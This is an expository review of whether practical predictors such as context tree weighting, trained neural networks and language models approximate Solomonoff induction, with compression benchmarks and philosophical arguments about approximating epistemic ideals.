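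We can estimate the probability that Y is 1 to within about 0.01 by tossing the coins 10,000 times. Estimating the probability that coin 1 is heads given that Y is 1 can be much harder, because we can only use tosses where Y is 1. If the puzzle has only one solution, we could toss the coins for trillions of years without seeing it.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always estimate such a conditional probability to within 0.49, which is barely better than answering 1/2 every time. If such an algorithm existed, we could use it to estimate the probability that coin 1 is heads, given that Y is 1. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the true probability is above zero, so some solution has coin 1 as heads. If the estimate is lower, the true probability is below 1, so some solution has it as tails. We fix coin 1 accordingly, add it to the observations,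 and repeat for coin 2. After 100 estimates, we have either a solution or proof that there is none.

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) applied results of this kind to psychology in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure*. Psychologists who model thought as Bayesian inference often respond to the objection that this inference is intractable by saying that the brain only approximates it. Kwisthout and his coauthors point out that the approximate task is usually intractable too. To answer the objection, a modeller has to identify a restriction on the inputs that makes the task tractable, and show that the restriction holds in the situations people face.

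One such restriction is on the shape of the network. If the connections form a tree, exact inference takes time roughly proportional to the number of variables, so we may not need to approximate for a network this simple. Silva notes that constraint problems can similarly be solved in time exponential only in the treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree.

### Are natural problems easy?

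These hardness results concern either the worst case or problems designed to be hard. A medical network rarely encodes a logic puzzle, and weather data isn't encrypted. The survey makes a similar point about machine learning. The impossible tasks include learning every function that a reasonably small circuit can compute, which nobody claims practical systems can do. Some restricted classes of functions can be learned in much less than exponential time. One is the class computed by circuits with a fixed number of layers that can also check whether a group of bits has an even or odd sum, though the known learning algorithm has to choose its own examples.

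An observer with limited computing power can also predict part of what happens in a hard environment. Finzi and colleagues divide the information in data into structure that such an observer can extract and a remainder that looks random to it. The output of a secure generator looks entirely random. In a chaotic system, the observer can't forecast the exact state far ahead but may still learn how often the system visits each kind of state. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows simple rules, an observer without enough computing power to simulate every cell can still learn to recognise moving shapes and predict where they will go.

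The reply that natural problems are easy seems right about much of the data people care about, and it may help explain why neural networks predict so well. But it replaces the assumption that the world is computable with the much stronger assumption that the world's patterns are easy to find. If a fast method succeeds because the world suits it, its success is evidence about the world and the method, and we can't credit that success to a resemblance to Solomonoff induction. Anyone who relies on this reply should also say which problems are easy.

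### Learning from samples alone

*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) avoids conditioning by choosing an easier task. In each of T rounds, nature presents an item, and the learner predicts only its label, 0 or 1, before seeing the true one. Any randomised program that runs within a known polynomial time limit may generate the items, and each item may depend on all the earlier ones. Before drawing the items, nature fixes the rule for the true labels, which comes from a known class with VC dimension d.

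For example, the items might be numbers between 0 and 1, labelled 1 if they are above some hidden threshold and 0 otherwise. This class has a VC dimension of 1. If a secure generator produces the numbers, the learner can't predict the next one, but after seeing a thousand labelled numbers, it can estimate the threshold to within about a thousandth. An adversary could make the task much harder by always presenting the number halfway between the highest number labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1. But to do this a hundred times for a fixed threshold, the program that generates the items must specify the threshold to about a hundred binary digits. A short program can do so only for thresholds with short descriptions, and the learner can prepare for those.

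The learner prepares by sampling from a time-bounded universal distribution:

1. Draw many sample runs from the distribution and collect items from them.
2. List all the ways that rules in the class could label those items. For N items, there are at most about Nᵈ ways.
3. Train one candidate rule on each labelling.
4. In the real rounds, pick a candidate at random according to its weight and use its prediction. Then reduce the weight of every candidate that was wrong.

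This works because of dominance, meaning that the universal distribution gives every possible run at least a fixed fraction of its probability in nature. At least one candidate agrees with the true rule on almost all the items in typical samples, so dominance also limits how often that candidate can disagree with the rule on items from nature.

Regret here is the learner's expected number of mistakes minus the number made by the best rule in the class. Let K be the length of the shortest program that generates the items within the time limit. Voitovych and colleagues prove that the regret is at most a constant times

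d log T + d K² 2ᴷ

and that the running time is polynomial in Tᵈ and in nature's time limit. They assume that the learner has a subroutine for finding a rule in the class that fits a set of labelled items, which may itself be slow for some classes.

For any fixed environment, the regret per round goes to zero, but the second term is enormous unless the environment is very simple. With d = 1, K² 2ᴷ is about 100,000 for a 10-bit program, 420 million for a 20-bit program and 10³⁴ for a 100-bit program. The guarantee is trivial until the number of rounds exceeds this term. Voitovych and colleagues compare their algorithm to Levin search, which has a similar drawback, except that its running time is exponential instead of its mistakes. They also describe an algorithm whose regret is only about d log T + dK, or around 120 for a 100-bit program and a million rounds, but its running time is exponential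 in the number of rounds.

A learner would do much better if it had a simulator that could continue any given history. For this case, Voitovych and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm whose regret is at most about √(dT(1 + D)), where D is the KL divergence of the simulator from nature. For the universal distribution and a 100-bit program, D is at most about 113 plus a constant. Over a million rounds, the regret bound is then around 11,000, compared with 10³⁴ for the algorithm that uses only samples. But continuing histories from the universal distribution is intractable if one-way functions exist.

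The sampling method also depends on the true rule being in the class. If the labels follow some other rule, even for thresholds, any learner that sees only a finite number of sample runs can be forced to make more mistakes than the best threshold, by an amount that grows in proportion to T. A simulator that can continue histories removes this problem too.

Fast simulators of that kind exist for some restricted environments. In a linear dynamical system, each state is a fixed linear function of the previous state plus random noise. A learner that doesn't know the function can average over the possibilities and still continue any history quickly. Voitovych and colleagues prove that its regret then grows roughly as the square root of T, whether or not the true rule is in the class. The learner has to assume that the environment is linear, which is a much stronger assumption than computability.

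## What have working approximations achieved?

Exact Bayesian prediction can be fast, even over an enormous class of hypotheses, if the class has the right structure. The standard example is context tree weighting, a method for sources with limited memory, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995.

### An exact mixture over trees

Suppose the next bit depends on at most the last two bits. It might ignore the past, or depend only on the last bit, or depend on both bits when the last one is a 0 and only on the last one otherwise. We can draw each possibility as a tree that sorts histories into cases. Each case has its own bent coin, whose bias we don't know, and the next bit is a toss of that coin.

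Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the prior over trees as a random procedure. The procedure starts with a single case that covers every history. With probability 1/2, it leaves that case alone. Otherwise, it splits the case into two according to the previous bit. It treats each new case in the same way, looking one bit further back each time, and stops at a chosen maximum depth. With a maximum depth of 2, it can produce five trees. The tree that ignores the past has weight 1/2. The other four split on the previous bit and have weight 1/8 each, because each of the two new cases may or may not split again.

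In each case, the predictor estimates the coin's bias from the bits that have followed histories of that kind. If those bits include a 0s and b 1s, it predicts that the next bit will be 1 with probability (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1). This is Laplace's rule with starting counts of 1/2 instead of 1.

We could run all five trees side by side, but there are 26 trees with a maximum depth of 3, and 677 with a maximum depth of 4. For a maximum depth of 24, the number of trees has nearly three million digits. Context tree weighting reaches the same answer by a shortcut. Any way of treating histories that end in 0 can go with any way of treating histories that end in 1, so the sum over all combinations is the product of two smaller sums, just as ac + ad + bc + bd = (a + b)(c + d). Applying this at every level gives one rule for each case:

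mixed probability = ½ × (own estimate) + ½ × (product of the two sub-cases' mixed probabilities)

At the maximum depth there are no sub-cases, so the mixed probability is the case's own estimate. The table shows the calculation after the bits 10101010, assuming two 0s came before them.

| History ends in | 0s that followed | 1s that followed | Own estimate | Mixed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
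| 00 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| 01 | 4 | 0 | 35/128 | 35/128 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 35/128 | 55/256 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 35/128 | 35/128 |
| anything | 4 | 4 | 35/32,768 | 245/8,192 |

The last figure, about 0.03, is the probability that the whole mixture gives to these eight bits. Its total log loss is therefore about 5.1 bits, compared with 9.3 for Laplace's rule. To predict the ninth bit, we repeat the calculation with a 1 added and divide the new result by the old one. The mixture predicts a 1 with probability 0.88, while Laplace's rule still gives 1/2. Each new bit changes only three rows, because it follows just one history of each length. With a maximum depth of 24, it would change 25 rows.

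Context tree weighting is a fast, exact mixture, but its class of models is narrow. If a sequence has 1s at the prime-numbered positions and 0s elsewhere, no fixed number of recent bits determines the next one, so context tree weighting would forever give most of the 1s a low probability.

### How training leads to a Bayesian mixture

A neural network can approximate a mixture without having Bayes' rule programmed into it. To train it, we draw an environment at random, generate a sequence from it, adjust the network's weights to reduce its log loss on that sequence, and repeat. The network receives only the sequences, without environment labels.

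Suppose there are two bent coins. One gives a 1 with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4, and each produces half of the training sequences. Out of 800 sequences, 300 from the first coin and 100 from the second begin with a 1. Of these, 225 and 25 continue with another 1. So after a 1, the next bit is a 1 in 250 of 400 cases, or 5/8, and the network minimises its log loss by predicting 5/8. A Bayesian who starts with equal weights on the two coins and observes a 1 changes the weights to 3/4 and 1/4. Her prediction is then (3/4)(3/4) + (1/4)(1/4), which is also 5/8.

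*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) gives the general argument. The probability that a training sequence begins with x is the Bayesian mixture ξ(x), the average of the environments' probabilities for x, weighted by how often each environment comes up. A predictor's expected log loss on the training data therefore exceeds the mixture's by the KL divergence between the two, which is zero only if they make the same predictions. Since the network's weights are fixed after training, to match the mixture it has to do the equivalent of Bayesian updating in its internal calculations as it processes each new sequence.

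The argument assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds it. The second assumption is stronger than the coin example suggests, because counting works only for short histories. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained each network on 64 million sequences, or about 2²⁶. If the data look random, a particular 40-bit history will probably not occur in the training data. The network then has to generalise from other histories, and the argument does not guarantee how well it will do so.

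### Networks compared with exact mixtures

Researchers can check a trained network against the correct answers given by algorithms such as context tree weighting. Genewein and colleagues review several such checks, most of which they took part in. The simplest used coin flips and an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. The LSTM's predictions matched those of the exact Bayesian method, and the researchers could match its internal states to the counts of heads and tails that method keeps.

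A harder test used a coin whose bias changes without warning. The exact method has to average over all possible change points. The networks' total log loss over 256 flips was within roughly 0.01 bits of the exact method's, and their forecasts adjusted quickly after each change. Networks trained with one distribution of change points did worse on data from another. The exact method designed for the first distribution has the same weakness, so this is further evidence that the networks had learned the prior.

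Grau-Moya and colleagues used context tree weighting with a maximum depth of 24 as their standard. They trained five kinds of network, in three sizes each, on sequences of 256 bits and tested them on 6,000 new sequences. The largest Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, matched the exact mixture computed by context tree weighting. Their predictions were almost the same even on individual sequences. The largest LSTM came close, and larger networks did better in every architecture.

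On sequences of 1,024 bits from the same kind of environment, the LSTMs got somewhat worse and the Transformers failed badly, whereas context tree weighting works equally well at any length. Genewein and colleagues think the likely cause is the way a Transformer encodes each symbol's position, since positions beyond 256 never occurred in training. The Transformer had learned to calculate the right answers on 256-bit sequences, and tests at that length gave no sign that it would be less reliable than the exact mixture on longer ones.

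### Training on random programs

The same method could in principle approximate Solomonoff induction if the training sequences came from random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this using a programming language with seven instructions for moving around a memory, changing the numbers in it, looping and printing. Each random program could run for 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and print at most 256 symbols, so even a perfectly trained network would match only a version of the universal mixture with these limits.

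Most random programs print nothing interesting. The researchers raised the yield of interesting ones by a factor of 137 by making the probability of each instruction depend on the preceding ones. They also proved that, under mild conditions, such a change preserves universality, because the new distribution over programs gives the same mixture as uniformly random programs on some other universal machine. Engineers can therefore favour programs that resemble the tasks people care about. However, the theorem gives no reason to prefer one such distribution to another, and the choice may matter a great deal over a finite run.

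Nobody could calculate the exact mixture for this data, so the researchers compared the networks with an upper limit on its loss. They took the program that had generated each sequence, removed redundant instructions, and calculated minus the logarithm of the shortened program's prior probability. By dominance, the mixture's loss can't exceed this limit. All the networks had a lower loss than the limit, although they had no access to the programs. But the mixture's loss may also be much lower, because many other programs may print the same sequence, so the comparison doesn't show how far the networks were from the mixture.

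Some of what the networks learned also transferred to other tasks. Transformers trained on random programs were slightly more accurate than a naive predictor on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. LSTMs transferred best to sequences from the tree sources. Grau-Moya and colleagues write that they cannot guarantee their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction.

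Genewein and colleagues extend the argument to language models. They reason that code, mathematics and literature come from a huge variety of processes, so training on them should produce a predictor for a broad, though heavily biased, mixture. They count large language models among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far, but accept that the gap between these models and the ideal is still large and will never close completely. The argument depends on what counts as an environment in the training text, which they admit is difficult to define. Without a definition, we can't write down the mixture the model is supposed to approximate.

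### Are neural networks biased towards simplicity?

A network's architecture can favour some patterns before any training. Chris Mingard and three colleagues studied this in a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Sterkenburg describes their experiment and questions the link they suggest to Solomonoff induction.

The experiment concerned Boolean functions, which give an output of 0 or 1 for each combination of binary inputs. With seven inputs, for example, there are 128 combinations, so any such function can be written as a string of 128 bits. A network with random weights computes one of these functions. Mingard and his colleagues found that simple functions were far more probable than they would be if all 2¹²⁸ were equally likely. A function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity, and it depended little on how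 they chose the random weights. They suggested that this bias could help explain why networks generalise well, if patterns in real data are also simple.

Some working approximations have used a version of the Lempel-Ziv algorithm as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. The algorithm compresses a string by replacing repeated stretches with references to earlier ones. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that practical compressors of this kind are not universal. Lempel-Ziv would treat a string with no useful repetitions as complex, even if a short program could print it.

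Sterkenburg's main objection would apply to any compressor. Every probability distribution corresponds to a code in which an outcome with probability p takes about −log p bits, so every prior favours outcomes that are short in some code. The match with Lempel-Ziv shows which code the network's prior resembles, but it doesn't make this prior a stand-in for the universal prior or give it the universal prior's guarantees. Sterkenburg thinks the useful next step is to ask which kinds of data suit this bias.

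Mingard and his colleagues claimed only a "qualitative similarity" to Solomonoff induction. They reported similar results with other measures of complexity, which makes the finding less dependent on the quirks of one algorithm. But any computable measure misses some short programs, so agreement among such measures can't establish a match with Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg's objection seems right about the supposed link to an optimal method, but it doesn't weaken the evidence for a simplicity bias.

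### Solving puzzles by compressing them

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, used compression directly to solve visual puzzles. Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-1 test consists of a few pairs of coloured grids related by a hidden rule, plus one more input grid whose output is missing. The shortest program that prints all the known grids, plus any grid in place of the missing output, would probably use the hidden rule and so print the correct output.

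Searching for that program would take far too long. Liao and Gu's system, CompressARC, considers only programs built on a fixed template:

1. A seed, which is a number written into the program, selects some random-looking values.
2. A neural network turns these values into probabilities for the colour of every cell.
3. A second seed selects colours from those probabilities so that the known grids come out exactly right.

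The better the network captures the puzzle, the shorter the seeds can be. Finding the seeds would take exponential time, so CompressARC minimises their approximate expected length instead. For the first seed, this length is a KL divergence, and for the second, it is the network's log loss on the known grids. Ordinary neural network training can reduce both. CompressARC trains the network on a single puzzle for 2,000 steps, which takes about 20 minutes, then uses its output for the missing grid as the answer.

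CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. With two guesses per puzzle, it solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the easier training set. A conventional network that trained only on the example pairs in the target puzzle solved 0.75%. Systems with access to more data do much better. Liao and Gu cite 40.3% for networks trained on ARC puzzles alone and 87.5% for a system based on a large language model in 2024. These figures come from several sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little.

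CompressARC's ability to solve any puzzles from so little data is impressive, but compression only partly explains it. Liao and Gu designed the network so that recolouring, rotating or flipping a puzzle changes its answers in the corresponding way. They also included operations suited to ARC puzzles, such as shifting a pattern by one cell, and used the training puzzles to guide the design. In effect, they chose a programming language in which the rules of such puzzles are short. The quantity that CompressARC minimises also leaves out the length of the network's weights, so it is only a rough measure of program length.

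### Do language models update as a Bayesian would?

Nobody can calculate the exact mixture for a language model's training text, but we can test whether the model's predictions obey rules that any Bayesian's would. One test uses exchangeable data, whose order carries no information, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Before any tosses, a Bayesian must give the second toss the same probability of heads as the first. Her average forecast after the next toss, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, therefore equals her current forecast. This is called the martingale property.

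In the example with two bent coins, the Bayesian's probability of a 1 starts at 1/2. It moves to 5/8 after a 1 and to 3/8 after a 0, which average to 1/2. Suppose a language model also starts at 1/2 but moves to 3/4 after a 1 and to 3/8 after a 0. These average to 9/16, so the model gives the second toss a higher probability of being a 1 than the first, which is impossible under any prior over coins of unknown bias.

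Genewein and colleagues report that Fabian Falck and his coauthors tested then state-of-the-art language models for the martingale property and found systematic violations. But they also cite work by Ekin Akyürek and others in which the methods that Transformers learned for fitting data became more Bayesian as the networks grew. Genewein and colleagues don't think the violations refute the theory, because it predicts Bayesian behaviour only from a perfectly trained network. They treat the violations as evidence of how far real models fall short.

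This defence is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to test. If any departure from Bayesian behaviour counts as imperfect training, we need a separate estimate of how large the departures should be. Genewein and colleagues list practical bounds of this kind as an open problem.

Another explanation is that the model learned from environments unlike the test. Its training text includes coin tosses that people invented, and people tend to avoid long runs. Order matters in invented tosses, so even an exact Bayesian mixture over human text could violate the martingale property on a list of tosses. The violations are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that a model treats the data as exchangeable than against the claim that it approximates some Bayesian mixture.

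Passing the test wouldn't establish much either, because a predictor can follow Bayes' rule perfectly over a tiny class of hypotheses. Laplace's rule, for example, has the martingale property exactly but can't learn to predict the repeating pattern 101010.

### Compression as a measure of closeness

We can turn any predictor into a lossless compressor that uses about −log p bits to encode a symbol to which the predictor gave probability p. The size of the compressed file is then the predictor's total log loss plus a small overhead. This makes compression a natural way to compare predictors on real data, where the true probabilities are unknown.

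Genewein and colleagues summarise an experiment by Grégoire Delétang and others, who used language models to compress a gigabyte each of text, images and audio. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The last column adds the size of the model, since decompressing the file requires it too.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Audio | Text, including the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
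| gzip (general-purpose) | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 48.1 |
| PNG (for images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 | 80.6 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 88.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla, though trained only on text, compressed images and audio better than the formats designed for them. The small Transformer, also trained on text, compressed text well but more than doubled the size of image and audio files, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to text.

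The comparison on text favors the language models, because every compressor had to work on separate chunks of 2,048 bytes. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) reports that gzip reduces a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes when it can process the whole file. The best entry on the same benchmark in September 2026 reached about 97 megabytes, including the program. It uses neural networks small enough that their size doesn't cancel out the savings.

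The last column matters for any comparison with Kolmogorov complexity, which counts the whole program. Chinchilla takes up 140 times as much space as the text it compresses. The model's size is fixed, so it would matter less with more data. On chunked text, Chinchilla saves about 0.4 gigabytes more than gzip per gigabyte of text, so it would make up for its own size after about 350 gigabytes.

In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2025), Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues looked for models small enough that the space they save exceeds the space needed to store them. They trained Transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio, and on every combination of the three. According to Genewein and colleagues' review, models with up to 20 million parameters beat standard compressors on a gigabyte of data, even when the model's size was included in the compressed size. But Heurtel-Depeiges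 and colleagues found that these models generally transferred poorly to kinds of data absent from their training. Unless transfer depends on the training data instead, it must therefore appear at some threshold, not yet located, between 20 million parameters and the billions in Delétang's models.

We can't tell from a compression score alone how close a predictor is to the ideal. The predictor's log loss is the sum of three parts: the randomness in the source, the extra loss that even the ideal would incur while learning about the source, and any further loss due to the approximation. We observe only the total. If a compressor reduces Wikipedia to 97 megabytes, the ideal might need 90 megabytes or 20. The file gives an upper limit on Wikipedia's Kolmogorov complexity, but we have no useful lower limit. Artificial data is valuable because all three parts can be known, as they were in the tests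 with context tree weighting.

A predictor with low average loss could also make large errors in rare environments, as Li and Teng's bounds allow. Every fast predictor does far worse than the ideal on the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, but ordinary benchmarks contain little data of that kind.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good compression is necessary for broad predictive ability but too weak a test of closeness to Solomonoff induction. It proposes comparing sequences that look alike to a conventional compressor but come from programs of very different complexity. For instance, we could pair 500 coin flips with the first 500 bits in the central column of Rule 30, the chaotic automaton for which Silva's system found a 74.5-bit program. A conventional compressor would save almost nothing on either sequence.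 Solomonoff induction would lose about 500 bits on most coin-flip sequences, but only about 75 bits plus a constant on the Rule 30 sequence. A predictor that had learned only surface statistics would lose about 500 bits on both.

This is a better test than compressing Wikipedia, but it needs unfamiliar programs, because famous ones may be in a language model's training data. The test can show which kinds of program a network recognises, but if cryptography is secure, every fast predictor, including any fast network, must fail on some pairs.

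Comparing the network's probabilities directly with the universal prior's would be even more informative. For short strings, researchers can estimate the prior's probabilities by running huge numbers of small programs and counting how often each output appears, which the same paper calls the Coding Theorem Method. The estimates depend on the chosen machine and cover only strings short enough for small programs to print often. For a page of text, there is still no reference value to compare with a language model's prediction.

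## Should a reasoner who cannot reach the ideal try to get closer to it?

Even if nobody can measure how far a language model is from the ideal, its designers could try to bring it closer. Solomonoff encouraged this attitude in a 1997 article that Sterkenburg quotes, where he wrote that his method could serve as a "gold standard" for induction systems. The advice to approximate this standard relies on two assumptions that are not always true: that methods improve as they get closer to it, and that we can tell when they are getting closer.

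### The case for a gold standard

Marcus Hutter compares the ideal with perfect play in chess. A program could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end of the game, but there are far too many lines. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching a tiny fraction of those lines and using rules of thumb to judge the positions where the search stopped. Similarly, chemists accept that quantum electrodynamics describes how atoms interact, but they usually calculate with simpler approximations. Hutter argues that it makes little practical difference whether an ideal is incomputable or merely far too slow to compute, since we have to approximate it either way.

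These examples show that an unreachable ideal can be useful, but they have advantages that Solomonoff induction lacks. The right move in a chess position doesn't depend on anyone's choice of programming language. Computers have also solved every position with seven pieces or fewer, so programmers can check their rules of thumb against the right answers. Chemists can check their approximations against experiments.

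Solomonoff (2009), in *Algorithmic Probability*, accepts that we can never know how close an approximation is to the ideal, but says that we rarely need to know this for practical prediction. We do need a way to search for good models, a way to compare them, and an estimate of how well they will predict new data.

He compares models by adding each one's length in bits to its log loss on the data so far. Suppose one model takes 40 bits to describe and has a log loss of 100 bits, while another takes 60 bits and has a log loss of 70. The totals are 140 and 130, so the second model gets 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much weight.

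He suggests estimating future errors by cross-validation, which means hiding part of the data, fitting the model to the rest, and scoring its predictions on the hidden part. This is sensible, but it works equally well for methods unrelated to Solomonoff induction. We also can't use it to determine which patterns will continue. After a thousand 0s, the hypotheses "always 0" and "a thousand 0s, then 1s" both get perfect scores on any hidden part of the data.

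### What Carr's defence of ideals supports

Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, defends norms of rationality that no human can satisfy, such as believing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. Critics object that people can't be obliged to do the impossible. Carr replies that what someone ought to do depends on how the possibilities rank from best to worst and which circumstances we hold fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by 6:00. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. The two statements are compatible because only the second holds her location fixed. On Carr's view, ideal and ordinary standards of rationality use the same ranking and differ only in whether they hold our cognitive limits fixed.

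A critic could still say that we only need the lower part of the ranking. Carr discusses Amartya Sen's remark that a hiker can compare two mountains without knowing which is the tallest in the world. She answers that only the top of the ranking is free of convention. Below it, we have to decide which limits count as excuses. We excuse people for slow calculation and limited memory but not for wishful thinking, although all three are common and practice can reduce them. Carr doubts that any principle separates the excuses from the failures.

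This is a reason to study ideals, but Carr says that getting closer to them may not always be an improvement. In one of her examples, a man infers in a single step from the basic axioms of arithmetic that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, so an ideal reasoner could make it. But by ordinary standards the man has made a lucky guess, and we would want him to use smaller steps that other people can check.

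Carr's defence also covers less than Solomonoff's advocates need. It suits norms such as logical consistency, which don't require an arbitrary choice, but the universal prior depends on an arbitrary choice among infinitely many universal machines. Carr even suggests that theories singling out one correct prior may rest partly on convention.

*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), a reply to Carr, argues that we should check whether the central results about idealised reasoners still hold in other settings before treating them as robust. The results for Solomonoff induction carry over only partly to computable mixtures, which keep the regret bound for every hypothesis on their list but are no longer reliable in every computable environment.

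### Does every method count as an approximation?

Sterkenburg distinguishes the descriptive claim that machine learning is making progress toward Solomonoff induction from the normative claim that researchers should aim for such progress.

He first objects to the descriptive claim. Any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of machine and caps, so we could describe researchers as approximating the ideal whatever they had invented. He says this is the wrong perspective for deciding what researchers should do.

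A defender of the descriptive claim can answer by choosing the machine before looking at the methods. Suppose a 20-bit program on that machine prints 1 and 0 alternately. The ideal then loses at most 20 bits on a million alternating bits, whereas Laplace's rule loses slightly more than a million. Laplace's rule is therefore far from this machine's ideal on that sequence, and a field that kept returning to such rules would not be approaching the ideal. Fixing the machine gives the descriptive claim some content because the claim could now be false, but its defenders would need evidence that it is true.

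### Which approximation should we prefer?

Sterkenburg's other two objections are to the normative claim. One is that the advice gives us no way to choose an approximation. It leaves open which machine to use, and even after we pick one, we can't tell from the theory which approximations will predict better in the short term. Neth's dilemma makes this more serious, because the differences between approximations may never disappear.

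If we fix the machine and a measure of distance from the ideal, such as the KL divergence, there is a fact about which of two approximations is closer. But we usually can't find out which, because Solomonoff says that no finite search gives us a useful upper limit on the remaining error. Li and Teng's results also imply that two approximations at the same distance can have very different worst cases.

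We can at least compare two capped approximations that use the same machine. Neither total for the observed sequence x can exceed M(x), so the larger total is closer to M(x). This is why Solomonoff advised looking for the largest total weight.

Getting closer to M(x) can make the next prediction worse. In the earlier example of a limit-computable estimate, finding more programs doubled the total for x but moved the estimated probability of a 1 from 0.8, the ideal's value, to 0.4. If the next bit is a 1, the log loss of the estimate based on more programs is one bit higher.

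Daoust raises a different worry about measuring our distance from an ideal. The comparison requires a reasoner and her ideal counterpart to have the same evidence, which is sometimes impossible. For example, a forecaster may know that her last calculation ran out of time, which would never happen to a reasoner with unlimited computing power. This worry matters little when the evidence is just a string of bits, because the ideal gives a prediction for every string, but it matters more when the evidence includes facts about the reasoner's own limits.

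### What does an approximation keep?

Sterkenburg's remaining objection is that every computable approximation lacks universal reliability, the property that was supposed to make the ideal worth approximating. Putnam's argument proves that no computable approximation has this property.

Solomonoff's best answer is that a search for better approximations will eventually bring the error as low as possible if we spend enough time on it, whereas any fixed computable method is certain to miss some patterns forever. He therefore counts incomputability as a desirable feature of his method. But the time needed is unknown, and a forecaster who stops searching according to an explicit rule is still using a fixed computable method.

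There is a better case for getting closer one step at a time. If we have a computable predictor and discover a program it doesn't include, we can average the two, giving each a weight of 1/2. By dominance, the new predictor's total loss is never more than one bit above the old one's, on any sequence of any length. If the new program is right, the new predictor's total loss is at most one bit, while the old one's might have been a million. To leave room for more programs, we can instead give the new programs weights of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, starting with the first, so that the original predictor keeps its weight of 1/2. All the additions together then raise the total loss by at most one bit over the original predictor's.

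An approximation can become reliable in more environments while losing almost no accuracy, even though it can never become reliable in all of them. Sterkenburg would probably say this proves his point that the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. He asks whether we needed all the mathematics for that. The averaging argument works for any Bayesian mixture, so he seems right that Solomonoff's theory adds little to it. The advice is still good when the extra hypotheses take little computation to run. Sterkenburg's alternative, thinking hard about which assumptions suit the problem, becomes more attractive as the hypotheses take more.

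### The problem of second best

Averaging in a new hypothesis is an unusually safe way to approach an ideal. In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting more of the others may make things worse. Similarly, a reasoner who can't meet one of the conditions for ideal reasoning may do worse by meeting more of the others.

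Suppose an ideal reasoner first gives two hypotheses, A and B, a probability of 1/2 each. She then sees evidence that is nine times as likely under A as under B, so her probability for A rises to 0.9. A second reasoner has two faults. He starts with a probability of 0.9 for A, and he ignores evidence. After the evidence arrives, he also gives A a probability of 0.9, because his faults cancel.

If we fix only the second fault, he obeys Bayes' rule, as the ideal reasoner does, but still starts from a bad place. His odds on A go from 9:1 to 81:1, a probability of about 0.988, and his opinion is further from hers than before.

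Improving an approximate predictor piece by piece may make its forecasts worse. If the prior is badly chosen, a more exact calculation may give worse forecasts than a rough one whose errors happen to offset the prior's.

### When does more coherence help?

Philosophers have studied this problem most closely for coherence. A person's credences are her degrees of confidence in various statements, and they are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Julia Staffel argues that incoherent reasoners can be more or less rational, depending on how close they are to coherence. Carr describes Staffel's ranking as based on distance from an ideally rational state. If some credences move toward the ideal ones without overshooting, and none move away, the result is better.

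Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 that it will rain and 0.4 that it won't. These add up to 1.2, so they are incoherent. The table shows how various changes to them would affect her squared error. If it rains, the error of her original credences is (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.20.

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Squared error if it rains | Squared error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
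| 0.8 (original) | 0.4 (original) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.185 | 0.985 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.889 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

Moving to 0.7 and 0.3 lowers her error by 0.02 whether or not it rains. Moving to 0.2 and 0.8 makes her just as coherent, but if it rains her error rises from 0.20 to 1.28. The number of coherence rules she satisfies is therefore a poor guide to whether she has improved.

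The fourth row is the most surprising. The obvious way to repair credences that add up to 1.2 is to divide each by 1.2, which gives 0.667 and 0.333. If it rains, this repair makes her slightly less accurate.

The reason is geometric. Plotted as points, the coherent pairs of credences form a straight line that includes both possible truths, (1, 0) for rain and (0, 1) for no rain. The nearest point on the line to her original credences, (0.8, 0.4), is (0.7, 0.3), and the squared distance between them is 0.02. The path between these two points meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance to either truth is 0.02 greater from (0.8, 0.4) than from (0.7, 0.3). Moving only halfway to (0.7, 0.3) also brings her closer to both truths, as the second row shows.

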